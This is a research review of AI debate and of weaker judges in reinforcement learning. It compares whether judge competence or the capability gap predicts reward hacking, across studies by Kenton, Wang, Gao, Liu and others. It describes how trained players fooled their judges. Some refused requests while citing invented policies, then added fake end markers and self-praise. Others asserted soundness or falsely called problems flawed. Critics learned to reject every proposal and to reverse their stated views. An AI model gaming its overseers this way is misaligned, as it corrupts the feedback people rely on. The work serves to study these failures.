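Most of this evidence doesn't show whether debate fails because the judge is too weak or because the gap between judge and debaters is too large. Carro and colleagues, the forum experiment and the main comparison in the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues each used one debater model throughout, so any drop in the judge's ability widened the gap by the same amount. Engels and colleagues varied both models and found that the judge's ability mattered while the debaters' hardly did. This is consistent with a minimum level of judge ability, but the stronger judges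 may already have known more of the answers.

The programming pairings that Elasky and colleagues tested come closest to separating the two explanations. The larger Qwen player led its judge by 8.5 points in solve rate, and the gpt-oss player led its judge by 8.7, but debate helped only the Qwen judge. A maximum gap could explain this only if it lay between 8.5 and 8.7 points, which isn't plausible. The Qwen judge solved 65.2% of the problems, and the judges that didn't benefit solved 59.0% and 52.0%, so a minimum level between 59% and 65% would fit all three results. But the Qwen and gpt-oss models come from different developers and may differ in other ways that matter, such as how they respond to criticism.

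No single solve rate works as a minimum across tasks, since debate helped Gemini 3 Flash even though it solved only 12.5% of the puzzles. The players it judged had a solve rate 50 points higher, the largest gap in the study, so a large gap doesn't by itself prevent debate from helping. The competence that matters may be the ability to follow and test a critique, which a judge can have even on problems it can't solve.

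The evidence therefore favors a minimum level of judge competence over a maximum gap between the judge and the players, but it doesn't establish such a minimum. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings are too few to separate the critic's advantage from broader differences in capability, and call their conditions a hypothesis.

A better test would pair each of several judges with each of several debaters on the same problems. In an invented example, one judge solves 40% of the problems and the other 60%, while one debater solves 70% and the other 90%.

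| Judge | Debaters | Gap | Does debate help if judges must solve at least 50%? | Does debate help if the gap can't exceed 35 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 30 points | No | Yes |
| 40% | 90% | 50 points | No | No |
| 60% | 70% | 10 points | Yes | Yes |
| 60% | 90% | 30 points | Yes | Yes |

The top row distinguishes the two explanations because the weaker judge there is close enough to the debaters in ability but still not capable enough. Experimenters would have to control for the debater's advantage, since a more capable debater usually has more to tell the judge. They could choose problems on which the weaker and stronger debaters are right equally often. They should also measure debate's gain against a judge that reads only the answer, rather than against consultancy, which can make a judge worse.

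Another test would use the same models but train the judge to evaluate debates, as the 2024 paper by Kenton and colleagues suggests. Current judges have had far more practice answering questions than judging arguments. If training made debate useful to a judge without raising the share of questions it can solve on its own, that would suggest the judge had lacked skill at judging, which a developer could train without closing the capability gap between the judge and the debaters.

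## Whether the gap or the judge decides how badly it is exploited

Replacing a judge with a weaker one usually both adds errors and widens the capability gap, as it did when Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge. To separate the two effects, researchers have to vary the judge and the player independently. They can change the gap by giving the same judge a more capable player, or keep the gap similar by matching judges of unequal quality with suitable players.

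Wang ran the most direct experiment of this kind, comparing the judge account with what Wang calls the gap account. Under the gap account, players exploit a judge faster and more deeply as the judge's lead over them shrinks.

### Twelve combinations of judge and player

Wang trained two Qwen2.5 players, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school math problems from GSM8K. Eight frozen judges supplied the reward, across 12 player-judge combinations with two to four runs each. The judges had no reference answer. The reward depended on how strongly a judge favored "Yes" over "No" when asked whether the final answer was correct.

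For each combination, Wang set an acceptance threshold at which the judge initially accepted 80% of correct answers. The threshold then stayed fixed while the judge's false positive rate (FPR) rose. The depth of exploitation is

depth = (FPR − starting FPR) / (1 − starting FPR)

A depth of 0 means that the judge accepts no more of the wrong answers than it did at the start, and a depth of 1 means that it accepts all of them. The Qwen2.5 judge with 7 billion parameters, for example, began by accepting 21.8% of the larger player's wrong answers and later accepted about 54%:

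(0.54 − 0.218) / (1 − 0.218) = 0.41

The table gives the average depth over steps 101 to 150 and the number of steps the player took to reach a depth of 0.5. The judge's lead is its AUC minus the player's accuracy, both in logits.

| Judge | Player | Judge's AUC | Judge's lead | Steps to a depth of 0.5 | Final depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 1.9 | 19 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | 0.4 | 30 | 0.98 |
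| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 1.8 | 19 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 0.3 | 21 | 0.97 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 2.3 | 25 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 1.9 | 39 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 2.4 | 26 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 0.4 | 46 | 0.80 |
| Llama 8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 2.4 | 44 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 1.0 | 37 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 1.5 | 90 | 0.41 |
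| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 2.7 | 192 | 0.37 |

The 192 steps in the bottom row are an estimate, because three of the four runs ended before the player reached a depth of 0.5.

Final depth correlated more strongly with the judge's AUC than with its lead. Wang used a rank correlation, which compares two orderings and equals −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other. Final depth had a correlation of −0.69 with AUC, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14, and −0.30 with the lead, with an interval that included zero. Speed had no clear relation to AUC (0.50) or the lead (0.17), since both intervals included zero.

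Wang had also planned two comparisons before running any player against the Qwen2.5 judge with 3 billion parameters. One compared that judge, 2.4 logits ahead of the smaller player, with the 7-billion judge, 1.5 logits ahead of the larger player. Under the gap account, exploiting the judge with the larger lead should take at least as long. Instead, the smaller player reached a depth of 0.5 against the 3-billion judge in 26 steps, while the larger player took 90 steps against the 7-billion judge. The smaller player's final depth was also twice as great. In the other comparison, the judge with the larger lead was again exploited sooner, with 19 steps for a lead of 1.8 logits and 37 for a lead of 1.0. In both comparisons, the judge with the larger lead had the lower AUC.

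The factor of 3.5 depends on the cutoff, because the 7-billion-parameter judge's final depth was just below 0.5. With a cutoff of 0.3, the factor is 2.6. Either way, the comparisons are evidence against the gap being the only cause, but it could still contribute.

### Judges of the same size from different families

How much larger the judge is than the player explains the results even less well. The Qwen2.5, Llama and OLMo-2 judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters were all about 15 or 16 times the size of the smaller player, but their final depths of exploitation were 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85. Within each family, though, players always exploited the larger judge less deeply.

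AUC ranks these three judges correctly but leaves a lot unexplained. The 8-billion-parameter Llama judge and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge had almost the same AUC on the smaller player's answers, 0.842 and 0.844, yet the final depths were 0.67 and 0.82. Wang screened eight other measurements taken before training for a better predictor. The one that best fitted the earlier runs was no better than AUC on three new judges. AUC ranked those three correctly, which a random guess would do one time in six.

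### What twelve combinations can't show

The correlation with AUC looks much stronger than the correlation with the lead, but Wang could not show statistically that the two differ. For final depth, the difference between them was −0.38, with an interval from −0.95 to 0.00. That interval is too narrow, because it treats the 12 combinations as independent although they share judges and players.

Only one judge, Qwen3 0.6B, was smaller than its player, and it solved problems about as well as the player. Wang compared it with the Qwen2.5 1.5B judge, using the same player. The player took slightly longer to exploit the smaller judge, and the final depths were practically equal. But the depth with the larger judge was already 0.97, which left almost no room for a deeper result. The smaller judge also came from another family and used a different prompt format. The experiment therefore provides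 almost no evidence about judges that are clearly weaker than their players, which are the ones pessimists worry about.

How badly a player exploits the judge may also depend on how much it can learn from the training. When Wang repeated the training with correct answers as the reward, the larger player's accuracy on held-out problems rose by 5.4 points, while the smaller player's rose by 2.2, which was within the margin of error. Seven of the 12 combinations used the smaller player, which could learn little math from this training even with a perfect reward. It could therefore raise its reward mainly by exploiting the judge. A player that could learn more might improve first and exploit the judge later.

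### One judge with players of different sizes

The clearest way to test the effect of the gap is to keep the same judge and change the player. Four of Wang's judges scored both players. Each judge's lead was 1.3 to 1.5 logits smaller over the larger player, so if the gap decides how badly a judge is exploited, the larger player should have exploited them more deeply. For three of the judges, the final depth was slightly or clearly lower with the larger player. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge it was higher, at 0.41 instead of 0.37, but the difference disappeared once Wang corrected for right answers that the answer-checking program had marked wrong.

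These results don't fit a simple version of the judge account either, because the judges had a lower AUC on the larger player's answers, which should also have led to deeper exploitation. The final depth of exploitation seems to depend on a property of the judge that AUC measures only roughly.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) had already tried this with a much larger gap in size. It studied when further training against a reward model starts to make a player worse. Human ratings were too expensive, so the experiment treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from its labels and then served as judges.

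During reinforcement learning, the player's true score followed the curve

true score = d × (α − β ln d)

Here d measures how far training has moved the player from its starting model (it is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them). The score peaks at

d = e^(α/β − 1)

and then falls. Gao and colleagues found that α hardly depended on the judge's size, while β was smaller for larger judges. To take invented values, if α is 1 and β falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the peak moves from a distance of 2.7 to one of 4.5, and its height rises from 1.4 to 1.8. A larger judge therefore allows more useful training before the decline.

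That result alone can't show which account is right, because a larger judge also narrows the gap in size. But Gao and colleagues also kept a judge at 12 million parameters and gave it more training data. The player then reached better true scores and overoptimized less, although the ratio of judge size to player size stayed the same. They also found weak evidence that judges with equal error on held-out comparisons withstood optimization equally well, whether their accuracy came from size or from data.

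Gao and colleagues also paired the 12-million-parameter judge with a player of 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion, making the player 500 times the judge's size rather than 100 times. The true score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model, and the difference between the judge's score and the true score barely changed. Results were similar with a 3-billion-parameter judge. This is the best evidence that a wider gap need not make exploitation worse when the judge is far smaller than the player. But it comes from only two player sizes, and the researchers doubted that their models could manipulate a judge deliberately and warned that the pattern might not hold for models that could.

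Newer players judged with rubrics gave a similar result. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained players to answer medical questions while GPT-4o-mini checked each answer against a list of criteria. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the judge had newly credited and measured the share of those credits that a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected. The share rose from 39% to 65% for a player with 7 billion parameters. For players with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, it started at about the same level and also rose by about 25 points.

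When Mahmoud and colleagues kept the 7-billion-parameter player but used a more accurate judge, gpt-oss-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21% with no upward trend. GPT-4o-mini and gpt-oss-120B made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, such as crediting an answer that met only half of a criterion, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, however, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) report results that match what the gap account predicts. They trained Qwen3 players to write stories, using a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before giving its verdict. The 8-billion-parameter player, which was larger than the judge, reached the highest peak but was the first to decline, at around step 130. The 4-billion player peaked at around step 320, and the smaller ones at around step 460, near the end of training.

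But with a judge of the same size that answered without reasoning, the 8-billion-parameter player kept improving until step 450. The size gap was the same, so it can't explain the early decline by itself. The two judges differed in training as well as in whether they reasoned, and Raychev and colleagues could not identify which difference mattered.

### Why accuracy isn't the whole explanation

Even if the judge matters more than the gap, several results suggest that testing a judge's accuracy beforehand wouldn't be enough to find a safe one. Raychev and colleagues saved copies of a reasoning judge at different points in its training. A copy that was right 79.2% of the time trained a better player than a later copy that was right 82.3% of the time. Lyu and colleagues tested how well different measurements predicted which loopholes their player would exploit. A judge's accuracy on ordinary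 answers did worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.379, though accuracy is the same for every loophole in a judge and so could only distinguish between judges. Exposure, which combines how often the player writes a pattern with how often the judge accepts it, had an AUC of 0.974.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty rewards and concludes that the kind of error matters more than the error rate. It describes an experiment by Lv and colleagues, who reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. The player still reached 72.0% on a math benchmark, compared with 75.9% with accurate rewards. Random errors like these mostly slow learning, because the player can't learn to cause them. In an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the faulty checker accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python". The player's accuracy on arithmetic tasks was 0.6% after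 training, compared with 85.6% with an accurate checker.

The view that the judge determines how badly it is exploited is therefore more convincing if it refers to the errors a player can learn to cause than if it refers to the judge's accuracy. Those errors also depend partly on the player.

### A small judge and tricks that fooled larger ones

Even a judge much more capable than the player may be exploitable if the player's success depends on the tricks it finds. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b as a reference judge and trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to imitate its scores. These smaller models then judged three players with 4 to 8 billion parameters on general user instructions.

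Players exploited every small judge that scored answers without reasoning first. Their scores from the small judge climbed to the maximum of 9, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. With larger judges, the gpt-oss-120b scores peaked higher and the exploitation came later, but it still happened, even when the judge had 14 billion parameters and the player only 4 billion.

With judges that had learned to copy the reference judge's written reasoning, the players' scores from gpt-oss-120b also rose, slowly at first and then much faster after 700 to 1,000 steps. Liu and colleagues read the outputs of a Llama player with 8 billion parameters, trained under a judge half its size, and found that it refused the user's request and cited an invented policy that banned exactly what the user had asked for. It then added a marker that made the response appear to have ended, followed by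 a note praising the refusal. The same strategy appeared throughout the 100 outputs they inspected. They rewrote the reference judge's instructions to warn about the trick, but the judge still gave these answers high scores.

They also misled GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a model compares two responses, GPT-4.1 preferred the Llama player's output to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash 89.6% of the time, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5. The other two players scored lower than the Llama player.

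The small judges' agreement with gpt-oss-120b did not predict these outcomes. In the table, 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Small judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Players' later scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning learned by trial and reward | 85.1 | Fell |
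| 4B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | Rose, through tricks |

The bottom two judges were the same size and had almost the same agreement, but only players judged by the one that had copied the larger model's reasoning found tricks that also worked on the larger model. Perhaps that judge had picked up the larger model's weaknesses along with its reasoning, but this wouldn't explain why the tricks also worked on GPT-4.1, which came from a different training process.

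In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the Llama player fooled two judges that were far more capable than itself. This is a problem for the gap account, although the experiment was not designed to compare gaps. It also casts some doubt on experiments that use a model as the standard of truth, as those by Gao, Mahmoud, Raychev and their colleagues all do. If a player's tricks also work on the reference model, exploitation looks like improvement. In a follow-up test of Raychev and colleagues' stories, there were only 42 of 80 comparisons in which a different Qwen3 model preferred the player that the reference model had rated higher. Wang's results don't have this problem, because GSM8K has an answer key.

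### An experiment that could settle the question

The missing experiment would use several judges from one family, all clearly worse than the player at solving the problems. The judges would differ in how many problems they can solve but be equally good at marking the player's answers. For example, the player might solve 80% of the problems and the judges 30%, 45% and 60%, while each judge marks the player's answers with an AUC of 0.80. The player should exploit the judge that solves the fewest problems fastest and most severely if the gap itself matters, and all three about equally if only the judges' errors matter.

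A second set of judges could each solve 45% of the problems but have AUCs of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90. The gap in solve rates would then be the same for all of them, so any difference in exploitation would have to come from how well they mark.

Smaller judges normally mark less accurately, so experimenters would have to give them extra practice. The results of Gao and colleagues suggest that this can work, since more data improved a judge of the same size. All the judges should learn by the same method, because equally accurate judges behaved very differently in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. The experimenters should also check that the judges start with similar false positive rates on the kinds of wrong answer the player already gives. Otherwise, one judge might have an easily reached loophole that its AUC doesn't reveal. They would also need an answer key, and judges accurate enough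 that the player can't drive all of them to a depth near 1.

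## Whether debate protects a weaker judge during training

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues reported that adding a critic kept a weaker judge reliable throughout a training run. Without the critic, the same player learned to exploit the same judge. The critic also raised the player's best accuracy, but only by about 2 points. Carro and colleagues say the experiment gives the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary training on a judge's verdicts. Earlier studies, by Radhakrishnan in 2023 and by Arnesen and colleagues in 2024, focused on whether the judge became more accurate. They trained debaters on multiple-choice questions about long passages and had them argue for the wrong answer half the time.

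### Three protocols

The player was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model that had already been trained on example answers. The judge was the public version of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which stayed frozen throughout. The problems were similar to those in the AIME math competition, with half used for training and half for validation. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers only to measure results, except in one comparison run that rewarded the player for matching them.

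Published test scores suggest that the two models are fairly close in ability. The released Flash model scored 72.0% on AIME 2025 (Google, *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card*, 2025), and Flash-Lite scored 63.1% with reasoning switched on (Google, *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card*, 2025). The player in the experiment was not the released model, and it initially solved slightly fewer problems than the judge, which solved about 66%.

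| Protocol | What the judge reads | Share of training spent on first answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | The proposer's solution | All |
| Answer and critique | The solution and the critic's response | About half |
| Answer, critique and rebuttal | The solution, the critique and the proposer's reply | About a third |

Both players reason before they write, and neither the opponent nor the judge can read that reasoning. The judge then votes eight times on whether the proposer's final answer is correct. If six votes favor the proposer, the proposer receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. A rebuttal receives the same reward as the solution it defends.

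Taking eight votes makes the reward less noisy but doesn't correct the judge's errors. If the judge accepts a wrong solution three times in four, that solution earns 0.75 on average whether the judge votes once or eight times. Adding different judges might not help much either. Carro and colleagues tried panels of three to seven models and found no significant improvement in accuracy.

For each problem, the training algorithm picks one turn of the debate at random. It generates the earlier turns once, samples several versions of the chosen turn, and continues each version to a verdict. It then updates the model on the chosen turn alone. The solver and critic share the same weights, so learning to criticize can interfere with learning to solve.

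### Accuracy and the judge's reliability

Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked early and then fell, and the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient declined steadily. With a critic, the reward rose less, the coefficient stayed roughly stable, and accuracy levelled off after about 40% of the training steps.

| Training | Runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | Lower end of the 95% interval |
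|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Answer and critique | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| True answers as the reward | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Kenton and colleagues express the gain as a performance gap recovered, with the answer-only result as the floor and the true-answer result as the ceiling. Using two decimal places:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 45%

This is a different floor from the one in the weak-to-strong experiments, where the floor was the supervisor's own accuracy. The judge here solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. With that as the floor, the two protocols compare as follows:

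answer only: (72.63 − 66.70) / (77.30 − 66.70) = 56%

answer and critique: (74.74 − 66.70) / (77.30 − 66.70) = 76%

With the judge's verdicts alone, the player got more than halfway from the judge's level to the ceiling, and the critic added another 20 percentage points.

However, the 72.6% accuracy is a temporary peak, and a developer would need an answer key to know when to stop training. Kenton and colleagues therefore consider the lasting accuracy more important than the 2-point gain.

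In self-play, the reward can stay stable while both players improve at the same rate. To check for this, Kenton and colleagues matched proposers and critics saved at slightly different points in training. Later proposers did better against the same critic until about 40% of the way through training, and later critics did better against the same proposer until about 25%. After those points, neither improved consistently, and the players did not seem to be cycling through strategies.

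### How certain the gain is

The paper gives a 99.87% probability that debate's peak accuracy is really higher than the answer-only peak. Kenton and colleagues say this is overconfident. The calculation treats every answer as independent, but the player answered some questions several times, and its answers to a hard question tend to be wrong together. If the data were therefore equivalent to only a quarter as many independent answers, the probability would fall to about 93%.

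For this calculation, Kenton and colleagues also pooled runs that were not identical, after checking that they behaved similarly. The three answer-only runs differed only in their random seeds, while three of the four debate runs had different word limits for the critic and the fourth used a different prompt. The researchers used the true answers to find the best moment in each run, which tends to select lucky moments and so may inflate all three peaks.

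The estimate that debate recovered 45% of the gap is less certain than the 2-point gain because it also depends on the ceiling, which comes from a single run. If the true ceiling were 75.9%, the lower end of its interval, debate would have recovered 66% of the gap. If it were equally far above the estimate, debate would have recovered 34%.

### What the proposer learned

The answer-only player learned to sound right. It inserted comments in the voice of the judge or critic, adopted an authoritative tone, relied on mathematical shortcuts, and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The judge often repeated the player's steps and accepted claims the player hadn't justified.

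In one late example, a boss puts nine numbered letters on top of a pile in order, one at a time, during the day, and a secretary sometimes takes the top one and types it. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. Letter 9 may already have been typed, or it may arrive after the secretary has typed some of the remaining letters. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are therefore k + 2 possible orders, and summing over all subsets of those seven gives 704. The player instead assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch, and counted one order for each subset of the other seven, or 2⁷ = 128. It then repeatedly said that its reasoning was sound, and the judge accepted 128.

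With a critic, the proposer didn't develop the same tricks, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. In one debate, it looked for the smallest value of an expression and assumed that a cubic equation had three positive roots. The critic objected that the equation had only one real root. The judge worked out that the equation could have three real roots only if all of them coincided, which would require a quantity to equal 3 when it was about 3.62, so it rejected the answer. The judge had tried and failed to solve the whole problem, but it could settle the disputed step, which is close to how debate is supposed to work in theory.

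Kenton and colleagues don't know how typical such exchanges are. They partly automated their analysis of the transcripts, and they can't fully explain which forms of exploitation debate prevents or why accuracy stays below the ceiling. The critic also exploited the judge in its own ways, and the researchers had to limit the length of its critiques.

### Tricks generalize better than math

The experiment also suggests why exploitation spreads so readily. When Kenton and colleagues trained the player on the true answers, its reward was much higher on training problems than on held-out ones. When they trained it with a judge instead, with or without a critic, the difference was much smaller.

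Cutting the training set to a fifth of its size widened the contrast. The player trained on true answers learned its training problems faster but did worse on new ones. The answer-only player lost less of its reward on new problems. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one problem to the next, while a mathematical technique may help with only a few. A player could therefore learn a trick from a few problems and use it on all the others. Removing most of the exploitable problems from a training set might not be enough to prevent this.

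### Was it the critic or slower training?

Debate training used a quarter of the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) used in answer-only training, because training two roles was less stable at higher rates. Only about half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. The proposer's way of solving problems may therefore have changed much less per step than the answer-only player's, and part of the protection could be due to slower training. An answer-only run at the lower rate might also have kept its accuracy for longer, but Kenton and colleagues don't report one. Slower training is a less plausible explanation for the higher peak.

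Best-of-n avoids the problem because it selects among answers without changing any weights. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), Gould, Martin and colleagues found that selecting answers by the judge's approval made the proposer win more often while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic removed this effect, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. Because this experiment didn't involve a learning rate, its result makes it more likely that the critic itself helped in the DeepMind runs. Selecting better critiques as well raised accuracy only slightly, and the gains were not statistically significant.

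### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

A judge that can't solve a problem should depend more on the debate, so extra turns should help it more. Kenton and colleagues tested this with their weakened judge, which had no private reasoning and a 50-word limit on its replies. According to Google, switching off reasoning lowers Flash-Lite's score on AIME 2025 from 63.1% to 49.8%. The word limit probably weakened the judge further, since a model without private reasoning can still work through a problem in a long enough reply.

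The weakened judge stayed most reliable with an answer, critique and rebuttal, less reliable with an answer and critique, and least reliable with an answer alone. The player's accuracy followed the same order. With a rebuttal, the weakened judge trained a player nearly as accurate as the one the ordinary judge trained with a critique but no rebuttal. Preliminary runs with the ordinary judge showed no benefit from adding a rebuttal, presumably because the critique already kept that judge reliable.

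Elasky and colleagues had found that rebuttals made no difference with untrained players, but left open whether they matter in training. These results suggest that rebuttals can matter in training when the judge is weak. In one example, the critic told the judge to examine a calculus step closely without naming any error in it. The proposer replied that the step was standard and explained what it established, and the judge accepted the correct answer. The proposer also learned to write less useful rebuttals, with bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic.

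The rebuttal did not restore the judge's reliability to its ordinary level. The Matthews coefficient started lower than the ordinary judge's with a critique, then fell at about the same rate. Kenton and colleagues infer that the rate of decline may matter more than the level, although a lower level slows learning. This fits earlier evidence that errors a player can learn to cause do far more damage than random ones.

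### Players told to mislead

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether training would correct players that began by trying to deceive the judge. They instructed the proposer to write a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. At first it did so, often clumsily. It drew conclusions that didn't follow from its own work, and sometimes wrote in the visible solution that it was supposed to give a wrong answer.

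Accuracy started much lower than usual but rose to a similar peak. By late in training, the proposer ignored the instruction and solved the problems. Kenton and colleagues hypothesize that this was the easier way to win. Suppose, for illustration, that the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of deliberately wrong ones. A player that can solve the problem then triples its expected reward by doing so. If the judge later accepts 80% of wrong answers, solving the problem raises the expected reward by only an eighth, so the incentive to be right is much weaker.

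This recovery doesn't depend on debate, because the answer-only player recovered too. As in the main experiment, debate led to a higher peak and a more reliable judge. With the weakened judge, the misled answer-only player was slower to begin exploiting the judge than an ordinary answer-only player. Kenton and colleagues think that it spent about the first 20% of training learning to disregard its instructions, and that by then its reward was already so high that it had less to gain from tricks.

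Both players were also told to mislead the weakened judge. The critic was told to defend wrong answers and attack correct ones, which in effect meant working with the proposer against the judge. The reward still set the players against each other, and the proposer reached about the same peak accuracy as in an ordinary debate. But the judge became less reliable, because the critic kept inventing errors and training did not correct this.

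Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test. A model can easily learn to ignore an instruction in the prompt if following it lowers its reward. The researchers leave misbehavior learned in earlier training to future work. They warn in their post that models that are already somewhat misaligned could collude to fool the judge, and they hope to avoid this by starting debate training before the models are misaligned enough to collude.

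### Remedies without a critic

Adding a critic takes more resources and makes training more complex, so a simpler change to single-player training would be better if it worked. Kenton and colleagues tried two such changes, and both did worse than the answer-only baseline.

In the first, the judge compared two solutions to the same problem, and its preferred solution won each vote. The player exploited the judge faster, although the researchers had expected that seeing a correct solution would make it harder for a wrong one to fool the judge. Comparisons efficiently trained the player to produce whatever the judge preferred, and the judge often preferred a solution for reasons unrelated to correctness.

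A simple calculation shows one weakness of comparisons. If the player is right 70% of the time and its two solutions are independent, exactly one of them is correct in

2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%

of pairs. In the other 58%, both are right or both are wrong, and the winner has to win on something else, such as style. Solutions to the same problem also tend to succeed or fail together, so the real share of uninformative comparisons is probably higher.

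The other change required the player to write its solution as short numbered steps, so that the judge could check them one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than in the baseline. Kenton and colleagues speculate that following the format left the player with less capacity for the mathematics. The judge also still has to find the wrong step, which a good critique would point out. Some versions of debate worked, but in preliminary runs that allowed draws, debate did no better than the answer-only baseline.

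### A critic trained to convince the judge of the truth

The critic's reward stopped rising fairly early in the main experiment. To find out whether the critic could have done better, Kenton and colleagues froze the proposer and used true labels to train only the critic, in two ways.

One version of the critic had to say whether each solution was correct. It learned to do this reasonably well, so the model could tell right answers from wrong ones. The other version had to persuade the frozen judge to reach the true verdict by supporting correct solutions and refuting wrong ones, and its reward rose only slowly.

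The two rewards measure different things, so their sizes can't be compared, but the slow progress suggests that much of the difficulty is getting the judge to use the critic's information. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts may be too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may change its first assessment too rarely. Either problem would limit how much debate can help. Supporters of debate expect the critic to improve along with the proposer, but that improvement helps only if the critic can persuade the judge.

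### From a modest gap to a large one

The experiment shows that a critic can help a judge train a player past the judge's level when the gap is modest. The solve rate of the player trained with a critic peaked only 8 points above the judge's, and the judge could have solved two thirds of the problems itself.

Some of the player's improvement may also come from more consistent answers rather than new mathematical ability. Wang found that early gains in the accuracy of sampled answers came mostly from players giving their most likely answer more often. In one pairing, sampled accuracy rose by 23 points, but accuracy with the most probable word chosen at every step rose by only 3.5, which was within the margin of error. If the same thing happened here, it accounts for part of the player's rise above the judge's level. This effect would have applied to all the protocols, so it doesn't explain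 debate's advantage over the answer-only baseline.

If the gap between player and judge were larger, the judge would depend far more on the players' arguments. When a player solves 74.7% of problems and the judge solves 66.7%, at least 8 of every 100 problems are ones the player can solve and the judge can't. These make up about 11% of the player's correct answers. If the judge solved only 30% of the problems, that share would be at least about 60%, and the judge would have to recognize most of the correct answers without being able to find them itself.

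The weakened judge is the closest the experiment comes to this situation. It was much less reliable than the ordinary judge when both had only a critique. Adding a rebuttal recovered much of the player's lost accuracy, but nobody knows whether more turns would compensate for an even weaker judge. The weakened judge also kept its knowledge of mathematics and its similarity to the player, which a judge facing a far more capable model might lack.

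*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), a theoretical paper, finds that noise in the judge's feedback can cause a disproportionate loss of accuracy in learning from debates. If a wider gap between the players and the judge makes the verdicts noisier, debate could become much less effective even if the players argue as well as before. The paper also finds that making the players opponents can work less well than having them cooperate.

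The experiment used one main pair of models, so it can't show how the critic's benefit changes as the gap between player and judge grows. Repeating it with the same player and several judges would help, particularly if some of the judges solved far fewer problems.

The results also come only from mathematics, where each problem has a definite answer. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasion to be harder to tell from sound reasoning on subjective tasks, which are the ones that most need a judge. They have not yet tested whether debate training makes a model less deceptive in other settings. For tasks with no answer key, they propose training smaller players and judges, then measuring the results with a more powerful model kept out of training. But exploitation could look like improvement in such a test, because the players in Liu and colleagues' experiment also fooled larger models.

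## Whether the critic exploits the judge instead

In most debate experiments, the same model plays proposer and critic, so both are equally far ahead of the judge. If a capable proposer can persuade a weaker judge to accept wrong answers, a capable critic may be able to persuade it to reject right ones. Debate would then shift the exploitation from the proposer to the critic without removing it. Two groups that trained debaters in 2026 found critics doing this, though they differ on how much it matters.

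### Better answers and a worse judge

Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B as both proposer and critic on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B in one set of runs and the same Qwen model as the players in another. One run rewarded the proposer for correct answers, and one based the reward on the judge's verdict on the proposal alone. The other two were debates, a shorter one with a proposal and a critique, and a longer one that added a rebuttal and a closing statement by the critic.

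With the Llama judge, the proposer's accuracy on held-out problems rose in every run. Both debates did better than the run without a critic and worse than the run with correct answers.

Meanwhile, the judge's accuracy in the longer debate fell sharply after the first 50 steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct proposals. The critic had learned to condemn every proposal harshly, repeating that it was incomplete or fell short of a proof. It also learned to say at first that the proposal looked correct, then call it wrong in the closing statement, when the proposer could no longer reply.

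The Qwen judge could tell right proposals from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start. It also came to reject more correct proposals, but more slowly and less often than the weaker judge. The Qwen judge was the same model as the players, so a critic doesn't need a capability gap to exploit a judge, just as Zhou's player didn't need one. The critic exploited the weaker judge sooner, but that judge was both more prone to error and further behind the players, so either could explain the difference.

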